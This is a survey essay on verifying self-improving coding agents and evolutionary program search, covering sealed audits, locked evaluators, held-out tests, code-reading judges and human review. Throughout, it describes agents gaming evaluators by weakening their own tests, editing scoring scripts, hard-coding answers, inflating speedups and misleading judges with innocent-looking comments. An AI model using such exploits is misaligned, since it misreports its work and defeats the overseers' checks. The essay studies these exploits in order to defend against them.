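*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes coding agents that improve a program of explicit rules instead of training a neural network. Such programs used to be too hard to maintain, because a rule that fixed one case would break another, and eventually nobody dared to delete anything. A coding agent can keep up with the maintenance, but it needs tests that record what the program could already do, and it must update them as the program grows. Weng warns that a policy can exploit a test that is too narrow.

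Other tasks have no benchmark. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that benchmarks exist for reviewing papers and grading proofs, but not for writing them. A search for better writers therefore needs another source of evaluation, such as a language model.

When an agent writes its own tests, its score can rise without the program improving. In an invented example, an agent is writing a program to play Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball and break bricks. The agent has written ten tests, and the program fails the three in which the ball bounces off a side wall on its way down. One edit fixes how the program handles one of these bounces and raises the score to 8 out of 10. Another edit replaces the three failed tests with simpler ones, because the agent has wrongly concluded that the failed tests misrepresent the game.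 This raises the score to 10, so the loop keeps the second edit.

This requires no intent to cheat. The program and its tests share a wrong assumption about the game, so the tests can't reveal it. The candidate's children also inherit the faulty tests, whereas they wouldn't inherit a lucky score.

*VERSE* (2026) reports a milder real case. A model improving an agent's scaffold wrote a tool that tested its drafts with made-up model replies. The tool could show that the code ran, but not whether the agent did better on real tasks.

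### Ten rounds of Atari games

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how far the results of self-written tests can differ from real performance. They had language models write programs to play five Atari games. Each run began with a weak policy and a few tests, and lasted ten rounds. In every round, the model could rewrite both the policy and the tests after seeing the test results.

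The researchers also played the final policy in 30 complete games that the model never saw. These games differed slightly from normal play, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action. The average score in them is the *deployment score*, and the *self-score* is the result on the model's own tests, from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 finished every game with a perfect self-score:

| Game | Self-score | Deployment score | Random play | Human reference |
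|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.00 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| Pong | 1.00 | −21.0 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.00 | 271.8 | 148.0 | 1,668.7 |
| Seaquest | 1.00 | 0.0 | 68.4 | 42,054.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.00 | 879.0 | 307.3 | 6,951.6 |

Across seven models and five games, every self-score was at least 0.70, yet 15 of the 35 policies did worse than random play. Six of those 15 were Pong policies that lost every point, scoring only 0.3 points worse than random.

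Some models never found a good policy, while others found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a deployment score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its self-score stayed near 1.00 throughout, so it gave no sign of the drops.

Coding agents can do much better than this at Breakout. Weng's agent, which used the older GPT-5.4, reached the game's maximum of 864 by playing full games, reading the real scores and watching replays of its failures. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the altered controls, so the feedback may not fully explain the better result.

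### Five rules for accepting a change

Guo and colleagues compared five rules for deciding whether a rewritten policy and its tests should replace the current ones:

| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| No protection | Lets every change through |
| Stricter tests only | Allows edits to the tests only if they make them stronger |
| Beat a baseline | Requires the policy to beat a trivial one on the model's tests |
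| Own tests with rollback | Uses the model's tests to accept a change, and otherwise restores the previous policy and tests |
| Sealed audit | Compares the new policy with the current one on hidden cases |

These are the deployment scores on Breakout. Each is an average over three runs, followed by half the distance between the best and worst run:

| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Beat a baseline | Own tests with rollback | Sealed audit |
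|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 |
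| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 |

Four of the six models did worse under a rule that allowed only stricter tests than with no protection against tests getting easier. The rule detects only visible weakening. In the invented Breakout example, the agent could require the paddle to stop within two pixels of the ball instead of five and still not test a single bounce, which would make the tests stricter but just as unrepresentative. Requiring the policy to beat a trivial baseline fails for a similar reason, since a policy can lose most of its skill and still pass.

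### The sealed audit

The sealed audit leaves the model free to write tests and use them for debugging, but takes away their power to decide. One round works like this:

1. The model submits a new policy and new tests.
2. A program outside the model's control plays the current policy and the new one on hidden cases, several times each, and averages the scores. These cases are separate from the games that produce the deployment score.
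3. The new policy passes if its score is no more than a small margin below the current policy's.
4. If it fails, the system restores the previous policy and the previous tests.
5. The model learns only whether the audit accepted or rejected the change.

The margin is a fixed share of the current policy's score, with a minimum. If the share were 10% and the current policy scored 14, a new policy with 13 would pass and one with 12 would not. Each accepted policy becomes the baseline for the next, so small losses can accumulate. Ten consecutive losses of 10% would leave about a third of the original score.

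All six models did better on Breakout with the sealed audit than with no protection. If the audit had no effect, that would happen about once in 64 times. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because there were only three runs per setting and they varied widely. Doubao's average of 35.1, for example, comes from runs that spanned 52 points. On three other games, the audit improved the result in 9 of 12 comparisons and tied in two. Both ties were on Pong, where the models lost every point with or without the audit, so there was no good policy for it to protect.

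A smaller pilot with four models gave each rule the same number of proposed changes. The average deployment score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with the model's own tests and rollback, and 15.4 with the sealed audit. The model's own tests and rollback therefore achieved about four-fifths of the audit's gain without any outside evidence. This weakens the argument that the audit works because it is independent, although the model's own tests did much worse in the main experiment.

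Telling the six models their audit scores after a rejection helped none of them, and five did worse. Doubao's score fell the most, from 35.1 to 12.7, but results varied so much between runs that the drop could easily be chance.

The audit is also only a sample, so it can accept a harmful change. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the deployment score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later changes, so the policy did not change again.

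### A limit on what the visible evidence can show

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why more careful self-testing may not be enough. Suppose that a rule accepts or rejects changes using only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the share of good changes it rejects and β the share of harmful changes it accepts, where a good change is one that doesn't make the policy worse. Then:

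α + β ≥ 1 − TV

TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how well the visible evidence separates good changes from harmful ones. It is the largest difference, over all possible results, between the probability of seeing a result after a good change and its probability after a harmful one. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both cases and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

The rule accepts or rejects a change based on the evidence, so its probability of acceptance can differ by at most TV between good and harmful changes. It accepts a share 1 − α of the good changes and β of the harmful ones. Hence 1 − α − β ≤ TV, which rearranges to the bound.

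Suppose that 95% of good changes pass all the agent's tests, but so do 75% of harmful ones, and that no other evidence separates them better. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2, so the two error rates must add up to at least 80%. Accepting every change that passes would reject 5% of good changes and accept 75% of harmful ones. A more cautious rule can accept fewer harmful changes by rejecting more good ones, but at least one of the error rates will always be 40% or more.

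The bound doesn't show that TV is low in any particular system, and TV may be high if the agent writes informative tests. It also doesn't show that a sealed audit is the only remedy, or even a sufficient one, because an audit helps only if its results separate good changes from harmful ones better than the existing evidence does. The error rates don't measure how often the agent proposes harmful changes, and a rule that accepts 75% of them does little damage if the agent rarely proposes any.

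### Self-written tests that helped

Self-written evaluators have worked when they could inspect the real result of a task. In *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one part of a system carries out an office task and another checks it, for example by opening the finished spreadsheet and reading its cells. Both parts can change their instructions as they work. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

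| Version | Office workflows | Banking service |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% |
| Checking procedure fixed | 35.4% | 47.1% |
| Checking procedure evolves | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| Search guided by the benchmark's scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

Letting the checker evolve added about two points, which is close to the variation between runs. Using real scores added more, but that version also used a different search method. Lin and colleagues restricted what the checker could change. The task requirements stayed fixed, and before a new checker replaced the old one, a separate reviewer that the system could not edit compared both on the same results.

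In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) had a model write a small set of judges from public information about its task and then froze them. The judges read records of what the agent had changed and decided whether it should try again. This outperformed the plain agent and required no labelled examples. A variant that kept revising the judges did no better than the frozen set.

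The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets its evaluators evolve but checks them against outside evidence. Each evaluator stays fixed for a period, and a challenger replaces it only if it scores higher on held-out correct answers or human decisions. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator. Otherwise, a candidate could appear to improve simply because the standard had changed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests retesting saved versions with both evaluators, which makes the scores comparable but doesn't show that either evaluator is right. *VeriEvolve* (2026) notes that several systems with changing evaluators still check them against a benchmark, a proof checker or human judgment.

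### Reusing a hidden audit

A hidden audit reveals a little information every time it returns a decision. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) makes this point about the sealed audit of Guo and colleagues with a simple example. Suppose the audit consists of one hidden task, drawn at random from eight, and each of eight candidates can do a different one of those tasks and no others. The first candidate has a one-in-eight chance of passing. If the system tests the candidates in turn against the same hidden task, each rejection rules out one possibility, so the next candidate's chance rises to one in seven, then one in six, and one of the eight is certain to pass. The winner can still do only one of the eight tasks. If a new task were drawn for each candidate, the chance that at least one passes would be about 66%.

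Numerical scores reveal more than decisions do. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026), a simulated attacker that saw the scores from a reused audit overfitted to that audit in all 20 runs. The attacker failed in all 20 runs when the audit used a fresh sample each time.

Fresh tests are often expensive, so Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, calculate how much more evidence should be required when a test set is reused. Their method, REUSE, returns only a decision to accept or reject each candidate. With one candidate per round, ten rounds can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of decisions, and each could lead the search to a different next candidate. REUSE therefore sets its threshold as if it might have to test all 1,024 candidates. To keep the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run below 5%, it allows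 an error probability of 1 in 80 in the first round. By the eleventh round, after two acceptances, it allows about 1 in 1.4 million.

The researchers tried this on a search for programs that classify forest types, with 200 rounds per run, 30 runs and a reused set of 2,000 examples. A search that always accepted the best-scoring candidate made about 390 replacements, of which 75 brought no improvement on held-out data. REUSE made about 96, all of them real improvements. The final programs were almost equally accurate, however, with gains of 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points. A standard correction that ignores the sequences of decisions also made no false acceptances, but it was so strict that accuracy rose by only 2.35 points. The experiment therefore supports REUSE as a safeguard that sacrifices less accuracy than the standard correction, but it doesn't show that leaked decisions were a serious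 problem in this search.

### When deployment changes the world

Even an independent audit with fresh cases can be wrong if the new policy changes the conditions it will face. A driving program may do well against recordings of traffic by moving into gaps between cars, but on a real road other drivers react and the gap may close. An ordinary test runs the old and new policies in the same world. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, instead define the real gain from an update as the new policy's performance minus the old policy's, with each measured in the world as it responds to that policy.

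They compared the two measures in 90 simulated decisions from two simplified poker games and a set of multi-agent games. In 51 of the decisions, the update that looked best in the test was not the best after the other players had responded. In a separate poker experiment, 2.5% of the updates that had looked like improvements made the player worse off when opponents adapted for one step, and 51.7% did so after eight steps.

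A test with high overall accuracy can still make this kind of error, because it needs to be accurate on the changes the agent actually proposes. Suppose a test ranks 100 policies correctly except that it swaps the 50th and 51st. If the agent proposes replacing the better of those two with the worse, the test will approve the change.

The remedy is to test updates in an environment that can respond to them, which usually takes a lot of resources. Wang and colleagues developed a method that uses a limited number of these tests on the candidates whose results are most likely to change which update is chosen. In a driving simulator with eight candidates and four realistic tests, the average loss from choosing the wrong update was 0.0055 with this method and 0.0435 with random selection of the candidates to test. In a second driving simulator and in the main multi-agent comparison, the results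 were too variable to show a benefit. All of this evidence comes from simulations in which the researchers decided how the other players and drivers would respond.

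## Checks on the evaluator and what they catch

Even an audit with fresh cases depends on scoring code, which can have gaps. To close them, engineers also write rules for valid output, block the candidate's access to certain files, restrict edits, hold back some tests, or have a second model read the code.

### Invalid or low-scoring

CacheCraft's repaired evaluator rejects an output of the wrong size as invalid instead of lowering its score. The distinction matters because a candidate may gain more from breaking a rule than the penalty costs it. Suppose a scheduling program scores 100 if it runs every job, and its speed score rises by 20 for each job it drops. The evaluator subtracts a penalty:

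score = speed score − w × dropped jobs

A program that drops five jobs scores 200 − 5w, where w is the penalty per dropped job. It scores 150 and beats one that drops none when w = 10, but scores 50 and loses when w = 30. The penalty works only if w is greater than 20, the gain from each dropped job, and engineers rarely know that gain in advance.

Google Cloud's guide for AlphaEvolve customers, *Reward hacking prevention*, warns that the system may ignore penalties in this way. It recommends making the penalty much larger and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that such solutions are invalid whatever their score. It also warns that when the objective adds up several scores, AlphaEvolve may raise one and neglect the rest. Finding better weights for the scores can take two or three trial runs.

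Written rules may not do much to stop agents from gaming a task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks and tested seven agents. They gamed the task in 60% of runs with the basic prompt and in 54% when the prompt included a rule about validation. The rule seemed to help with GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62% to 38%, but DeepSeek's rate rose from 51% to 59%.

Rejecting every faulty program also discards the good ideas that some of them contain. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of −10,000 or lower for programs that fail basic safety and validity tests, which makes AlphaEvolve ignore them. For correctness tests, it recommends partial credit, so that a program that passes four tests out of five scores 0.8 and the search can build on it. The guide also suggests treating hard constraints as soft penalties, which brings back the risk that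 a candidate will break a constraint and still gain more than it loses to the penalty.

*Let the Barbarians In* also favours low scores or repairs over outright rejection. In one of its searches, a program timed out after 600 seconds. After a model repaired it, it ran in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. The original had not finished, so it had no false score to spread. An evaluator can allow repairs to programs that crash or stall and still reject those that run but break a rule.

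ShinkaEvolve uses only correct programs for further evolution, while OpenEvolve has no separate correctness check. With either framework, someone has to think of the rules a correct program must meet. In the task where a candidate gave 97% of a model's experts zero weight, the researchers required at least one copy of every expert only after they had seen the exploit.

### Code and data out of reach

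Output rules are no use if a candidate can change the code that applies them. The evaluator in *Progress over Points* inserts its own data and loss function when a program runs, fixes the length of the test sequences, and prevents changes to the masks that control which parts of the text the model can use for a prediction. Because the evaluator supplies the loss function, the search can't discover a better way to calculate the loss. The paper accepts this limitation and suggests that a future version could check whether a new loss function is equivalent to the old one.

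Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured what such locks achieve separately and together. Their agents improved machine learning models in a workspace that also contained the evaluation script and the test data. An agent could cheat by changing the script or by reading test data during training. One lock calculated the score with a clean copy of the evaluation code kept elsewhere, and another blocked access to the test files during training. The table shows how often scripted attacks succeeded, with 120 runs per setting for each of two models:

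| Locks | Changing the evaluation | Reading test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Clean evaluation code | 0% | 100% |
| Test files blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

The scripts attempted the same attacks every time, so these figures show which lock stops which attack, but not how well the locks would resist a search for new attacks.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents told only to improve the score. The agents tried to change the evaluation in half of their runs and never read the test data during training. With clean evaluation code, none of the attempts affected the score. This rate of attempts may not apply to other agents, because the models were small and any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, even a careless one.

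The locks increased the median running time by about 2% when the agent made no changes, and the evaluation lock increased it by 25–31% with active agents. The file monitor could miss a program that read test data through a separate process.

Google Cloud gives AlphaEvolve's customers a list of similar precautions:

- Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see.
- Confirm that the code outside the editable block is unchanged.
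- Reject programs that use certain Python features, such as `exec` and `getattr`, which can run or reach other code.
- Run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs, which exposes programs that exploit randomness.
- Check the running time, because a program that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answer.

These checks would stop many kinds of tampering, but the toy sorting function that discarded duplicates would pass all of them. It changes nothing outside its own code, returns the same wrong list each time and takes a plausible time to run. To catch it, the evaluator has to compare the numbers in the output with those in the input.

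### Diffs and full rewrites

*Let the Barbarians In* reports that gaming was more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it returned a diff. It gives no counts but describes two cases.

On PRISM, one full rewrite deleted the variable that stored the GPU memory limit. The program caught the resulting Python error and continued without a limit. On Cloudcast, where the model was supposed to improve only the route-finding function, a full rewrite left out some of the data and appeared to cut costs by 90%.

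With diffs, engineers can place the memory limit outside the region the model may edit. The paper recommends starting with diffs and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Before allowing full rewrites, engineers should remove from the file any code that the search doesn't need to change. Restricting edits may slow progress, since Pelleriti and colleagues found that edits restructuring a program were more likely to raise its score.

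A diff protects the rest of the file only if the software enforces the boundary, and OpenEvolve failed to enforce it in the long CacheCraft search by Poudel and colleagues. A limit on the number of changed lines would not have stopped the exploit in that search either, because it required deleting only five characters.

### Held-out tests

A candidate can overfit to the search examples even if it doesn't tamper with the evaluator. *Harmony Harness* (2026), a study of evolving agent scaffolds, found this repeatedly with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some evolved agents had hard-coded the pattern of crashes in the search tasks. They guessed correctly often enough for the search to accept them, but none of the gain carried over to other tasks. The paper also describes a search that reported perfect scores on 30 security tasks, where the original agent had a combined score of 46.7. The result was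 an artifact, and the paper recommends evaluating security on tasks outside the search.

The amount of feedback also affects the result. In one search, *Let the Barbarians In* evolved a policy for renting cheap cloud machines that can become unavailable at short notice. Costs fell by 7.7% when the model was given only the total cost, by 13.0% when it was given the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it was given a detailed breakdown of every case. The paper attributes the smaller saving with full detail to overfitting.

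*EvilGenie* measured how well held-out tests detect gaming. Three coding agents each attempted 154 hard programming problems, and the researchers hid 30% of the tests for each problem, up to a maximum of ten. Of the 462 submissions, 14 passed every visible test but failed a hidden one:

| What the 14 programs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Gaming, such as storing the answers to visible tests | 7 |
| Heuristics that worked only on some inputs | 3 |
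| Honest but too slow | 3 |
| Honest but wrong on an unusual case | 1 |

Relying on the hidden tests alone would have wrongly flagged four legitimate programs. Three heuristic programs by Claude Code also went undetected because they passed all the tests without solving the problem in general. One heuristic in the study solves small inputs by brute force and prints zero for large ones. Such a program can pass hidden tests if they come from the same collection as the visible tests and omit the same cases.

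Held-out tests are least likely to catch a fault in the scoring code. A CacheCraft policy that kept every token would have scored well on hidden questions too. A sealed audit has the same limitation if it uses the faulty code.

### A second model that reads the code

A model that reads a program may notice an exploit that no test covers. *EvilGenie* gave several models the problem statement and the final program, and asked them to classify the solution. GPT-5's errors as a judge were few:

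| Problems | Submissions | Wrongly accused | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tests | 290 | 1 | 0 |
| Ambiguous or incorrect tests | 18 | 2 | 2 |

The paper concludes that judges detected gaming better than held-out tests did. However, only 12 of the 308 submissions involved gaming. People also checked only a sample of the programs that no detector had flagged, so the judges may have missed others. Short contest programs are also easier to judge than large projects, and other researchers found that judges performed worse on large projects.

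*EvilGenie* and *RewardHackingAgents* both test single agents, not evolving populations. When a judge misses a single agent's exploit, one result is wrong, but in an evolutionary search the exploit can become a parent, and the search has many chances to produce one that the judge misses. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each exploit, the chance that it misses at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 exploits, it is more than 99%. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, warns that a verifier's accuracy on candidates produced without a search overstates its value once something optimizes against it.

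*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (May 2026) describes Vesper, an evolutionary search system in which coding agents write the programs. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Candidates flagged as exploits can't become parents. This check is stricter than the self-critique in Weco AI's experiments, which added comments to the prompt and had mixed results.

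The task was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Each setting had two runs of 40 million tokens. In some of them, the agents could also query a database of earlier attempts. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini always did the inspecting:

| Model writing the programs | Database | Flagged | Best score with inspection | Best score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
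| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without inspection, some programs written by the stronger model scored above 10¹⁰, which is impossible without exploiting the evaluator. For the last column, the researchers discarded every score above 3. The best remaining score matched or beat the best score with inspection, so the exploits hadn't prevented the search from finding good legitimate programs, perhaps because it used five islands.

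*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* presents inspection as helpful with the stronger model, but the final scores don't show a benefit. Inspection uses tokens, so each search produced fewer programs. The paper gives no error rates for the inspecting agent, so it is unclear how many flagged programs were legitimate or how many exploits the agent missed.

The simple cap worked because the exploits were crude. The circles can't overlap, so their total area, π times the sum of the squared radii, is at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the 26 radii is then at most √(26/π), or about 2.877. But a false score of 2.64 would pass either cap and look like a new record. An agent that reads the code might catch it, and an evaluator that checks every circle's position would.

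A program's claims about itself can also mislead a judge. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning got exploits past judges with unfaithful explanations and innocent-looking comments. Printing "All tests passed!" was also linked to more judge errors, but only weakly (correlation −0.035). The comment in the Darwin Gödel Machine's edit, which described removing the markers as a format change, could mislead a judge in the same way.

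Inspecting code before it runs matters when running it is itself a risk. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trains models for machine learning work, a judge reads each program first. If the judge detects gaming, the program gets a score of −0.5 without being run. An evolutionary search could do the same, so that a detected exploit could not tamper with the evaluator.

### Can engineers close every gap?

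On one view, every exploit reveals a missing rule that engineers can add. The requirement for at least one copy of every expert is one such rule. *Gaia2* (2026) describes another case, in which an agent in reinforcement learning learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which led the model judging them to accept wrong answers. A general check on the style of the answers solved the problem.

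The opposing view is that a stronger search will keep finding new gaps, including gaps in the added rules. On this view, a long list of repairs does not show how many exploits remain.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, provide evidence for both positions. They automated the repair of evaluators with three roles:

1. A *hacker* tries to pass the evaluator without doing the task.
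2. A *fixer* changes the evaluator to block the exploit.
3. A *solver* attempts the task honestly. The system keeps the change only if the solver still passes.

The process repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. Gemini 3 Flash played the hacker and the fixer, and the researchers then tested the repaired evaluators against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tried the system on KernelBench, where all the tasks share one evaluator, and on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which covers varied work on a computer's command line:

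| | KernelBench, before | After | Terminal Bench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using known exploits that succeeded | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints that succeeded | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts accepted | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench result supports the view that engineers can add the missing rules. Attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 also fell to zero, so a weaker model had built defences that held against two stronger ones. The weaker model had the advantage of reading the evaluator's code, which the attackers couldn't. The tasks also shared their repairs, and the final evaluator for the first task included repairs from 13 others.

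Some of these repairs go against common advice. Google Cloud recommends fixed random seeds, which make scores repeatable, but the repaired KernelBench evaluator uses unpredictable seeds so a program can't anticipate the test inputs. Ofria's experiments with digital organisms had shown the danger of a test that always looks the same.

Other repairs made the evaluators too strict. On KernelBench, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference solution to save resources. That solution didn't use the standard PyTorch function for loading custom kernels, so it still passed when the fixer blocked that function. The final evaluator stopped every attack but also rejected every honest attempt. The researchers had to show the fixer these failures and have it relax the rules, which restored the acceptance rate without letting the attacks through. On Terminal Bench, the evaluators became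 stricter towards honest work even though a model acted as the solver.

The Terminal Bench results fit the opposing view better, since more than a third of the attacks using known exploits still succeeded. Some tasks have several independent gaps. In a task from another benchmark, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Agents passed by installing fake software packages, running a dummy process with the expected name, or replacing the command that reports the resolutions. Blocking one exploit left the others open. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) draws the same conclusion from an audit of 1,860 tasks.

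Even on KernelBench, the hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. The evaluator calculates speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by the candidate's, so one of these exploits found the reference program in memory and made it do extra work, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. An attacker without access to the evaluator's code never found this exploit in 49 attempts on that task. The zero in the table therefore means only that the tested attacks failed, and other exploits may remain.

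Changing the evaluator can't close some gaps. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Ordinary deletion leaves the same visible result inside the test environment, so no check on that result can show whether the agent overwrote the file first. To close this gap, the designers would have to change the environment.

Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models game evaluators more. In Vesper's searches, only the stronger model's programs were flagged, but the comparison involved two models on one problem. *EvilGenie* found no clear trend over time across all the models it tested, though Anthropic's reasoning models gamed less as they became more capable. The paper notes that gaming may have moved to harder tasks.

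*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a stronger judge reduced gaming during training but did not eliminate it.

Whether repairing an evaluator can end gaming probably depends on the task. For a 4×4 matrix multiplication method, a computer can check every equation that defines a correct answer, so the list of rules is complete. KernelBench is less clear-cut, but its shared evaluator lets engineers make their repairs in one place. For varied tasks such as those in Terminal Bench, the evidence so far suggests that repairs reduce gaming but don't end it.

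A more direct test would run increasingly strong evolutionary searches against the same repaired evaluator and count the new exploits. Zhong and colleagues come closest to this, but the attacks in their final tests were separate attempts, whereas an evolutionary search could keep a partly successful exploit and improve it.

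## What people review, and what passes unseen

Automatic checks catch the faults someone thought to test for. A person reading the code may notice others, as researchers did with the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers and CacheCraft's missing slice. How much of a search people can read depends on how many candidates it produces and how fast.

### Reading time and search time

The table below compares the two speeds, using run times from *Let the Barbarians In*, Poudel and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues. Reading time is set at five minutes per candidate, enough to compare a short edit with its parent but not to check a long program closely. The AlphaEvolve row is an invented example that fits the earlier description of runs that last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

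| Search | Candidates | Duration | Time per candidate | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (example) | 30,000 | 3 days | 9 seconds | 2,500 hours |
| Ten computer systems tasks in *Let the Barbarians In* | 100 per run | 1–8 hours | 0.6–4.8 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| CacheCraft, short run | 25 | 3.5 hours | 8.5 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| CacheCraft, long run | 1,500 | About 3 weeks | 20 minutes | 125 hours |
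| Evo-Bench, at its limits | 20 | 48 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | About 2 weeks | 4.2 hours | 6.7 hours |

At five minutes per agent, one person could have read every agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run by spending half an hour a day on it. Five minutes is probably too little, since one edit rewrote a tool and added a 65-line test file. Even at an hour per agent, the reading would have taken two working weeks, about as long as the search. Reading every program from CacheCraft's long run would have taken one person three weeks of full-time work. Only about 12% of those programs passed the early tests and entered the archive, and reading just those would have taken about 15 hours.

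Slow evaluation makes full review more practical. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. If 100 machines shared that work, they would finish about one candidate an hour, and a person could easily keep up.

Large comparisons of search methods can produce more programs than one person could practically read. The IBM audit covered 600 runs of 200 candidates each, or 120,000 programs. Reading them at five minutes each would take 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work.

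In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, IBM researchers went through each run in order and reran a program only if its score would beat the best valid score so far. This took about six reruns per run instead of 200. They did this automatically on two of the five tasks. A person reading six programs from each of the 600 runs would need 300 hours. This method skips any program that became a parent without ever having the best score.

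### Where people step in

People concentrate on a few points in the process. *Let the Barbarians In* surveyed more than 30 computer systems researchers and found that designing and evaluating solutions takes about 40% of a project's time. A search loop automates that part. People still choose the problem, build the evaluator and write up the result. During a run, they can also watch candidates appear, adjust the prompt or stop the search.

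CacheCraft shows that decisions between runs can matter a lot. Its first three searches combined the same five signals to decide which tokens to keep, and their best scores were 76.9, 83.0 and 83.6. A fourth search added information about the user's question and reached 85.5. All four searches scored policies on discarding only 12% of the cache. When Poudel and colleagues used the fourth policy to discard 83%, it fell about 40 points behind existing methods.

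They changed the target to 83%, looked for better signals in the research literature and wrote a new starting program. That program scored about 91.2 before the search began, and 25 iterations added about 0.2. Anyone who watched only the scores of the first four searches would have seen steady progress.

Approval for use is another point of review. Novikov and colleagues describe the checks on four changes that AlphaEvolve made to Google's own systems:

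| Change | Automatic evidence | Human confirmation described |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | Simulations, including recent workloads the search had not used, then measurements after deployment | None |
| Tile sizes for Gemini's kernel | Timing on real chips, with a held-out set of matrix shapes | None |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's AI chip | Tests that the circuit still did the same job | TPU designers |
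| Compiled code for attention | Comparison with the original on random inputs | Experts, for all possible inputs |

Engineers may also have read the first two changes, but the white paper doesn't mention it. Closer review of the circuit would make sense, because a faulty circuit could corrupt every calculation that used it, while mistakes in the other two changes could only waste resources.

The circuit edit removed some unnecessary bits. AlphaEvolve wrote it in Verilog, the standard language for describing hardware, so the designers could review it as they would a colleague's change. Software used later in the design process independently found the same saving. Readability was also one of Google's reasons for choosing the scheduling rule.

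A reviewer also needs the power to stop the version already in use. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the risk of a rule that keeps the current program when all the proposed replacements fail a safety test. If the current program has failed the test too, the rule leaves a known failure running.

### What a stored lineage allows

A stored lineage lets a reviewer find where a fault came from. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114, which removed the markers, was two edits away from the original agent, so a reviewer would have only those two to read. With a test for the fault, a reviewer doesn't have to read all of a longer lineage. Suppose the first version is clean, the last is faulty and there are 64 edits between them. If the fault persisted once it appeared, the reviewer can test the middle version, discard half the lineage and repeat, which identifies the responsible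 edit in six tests.

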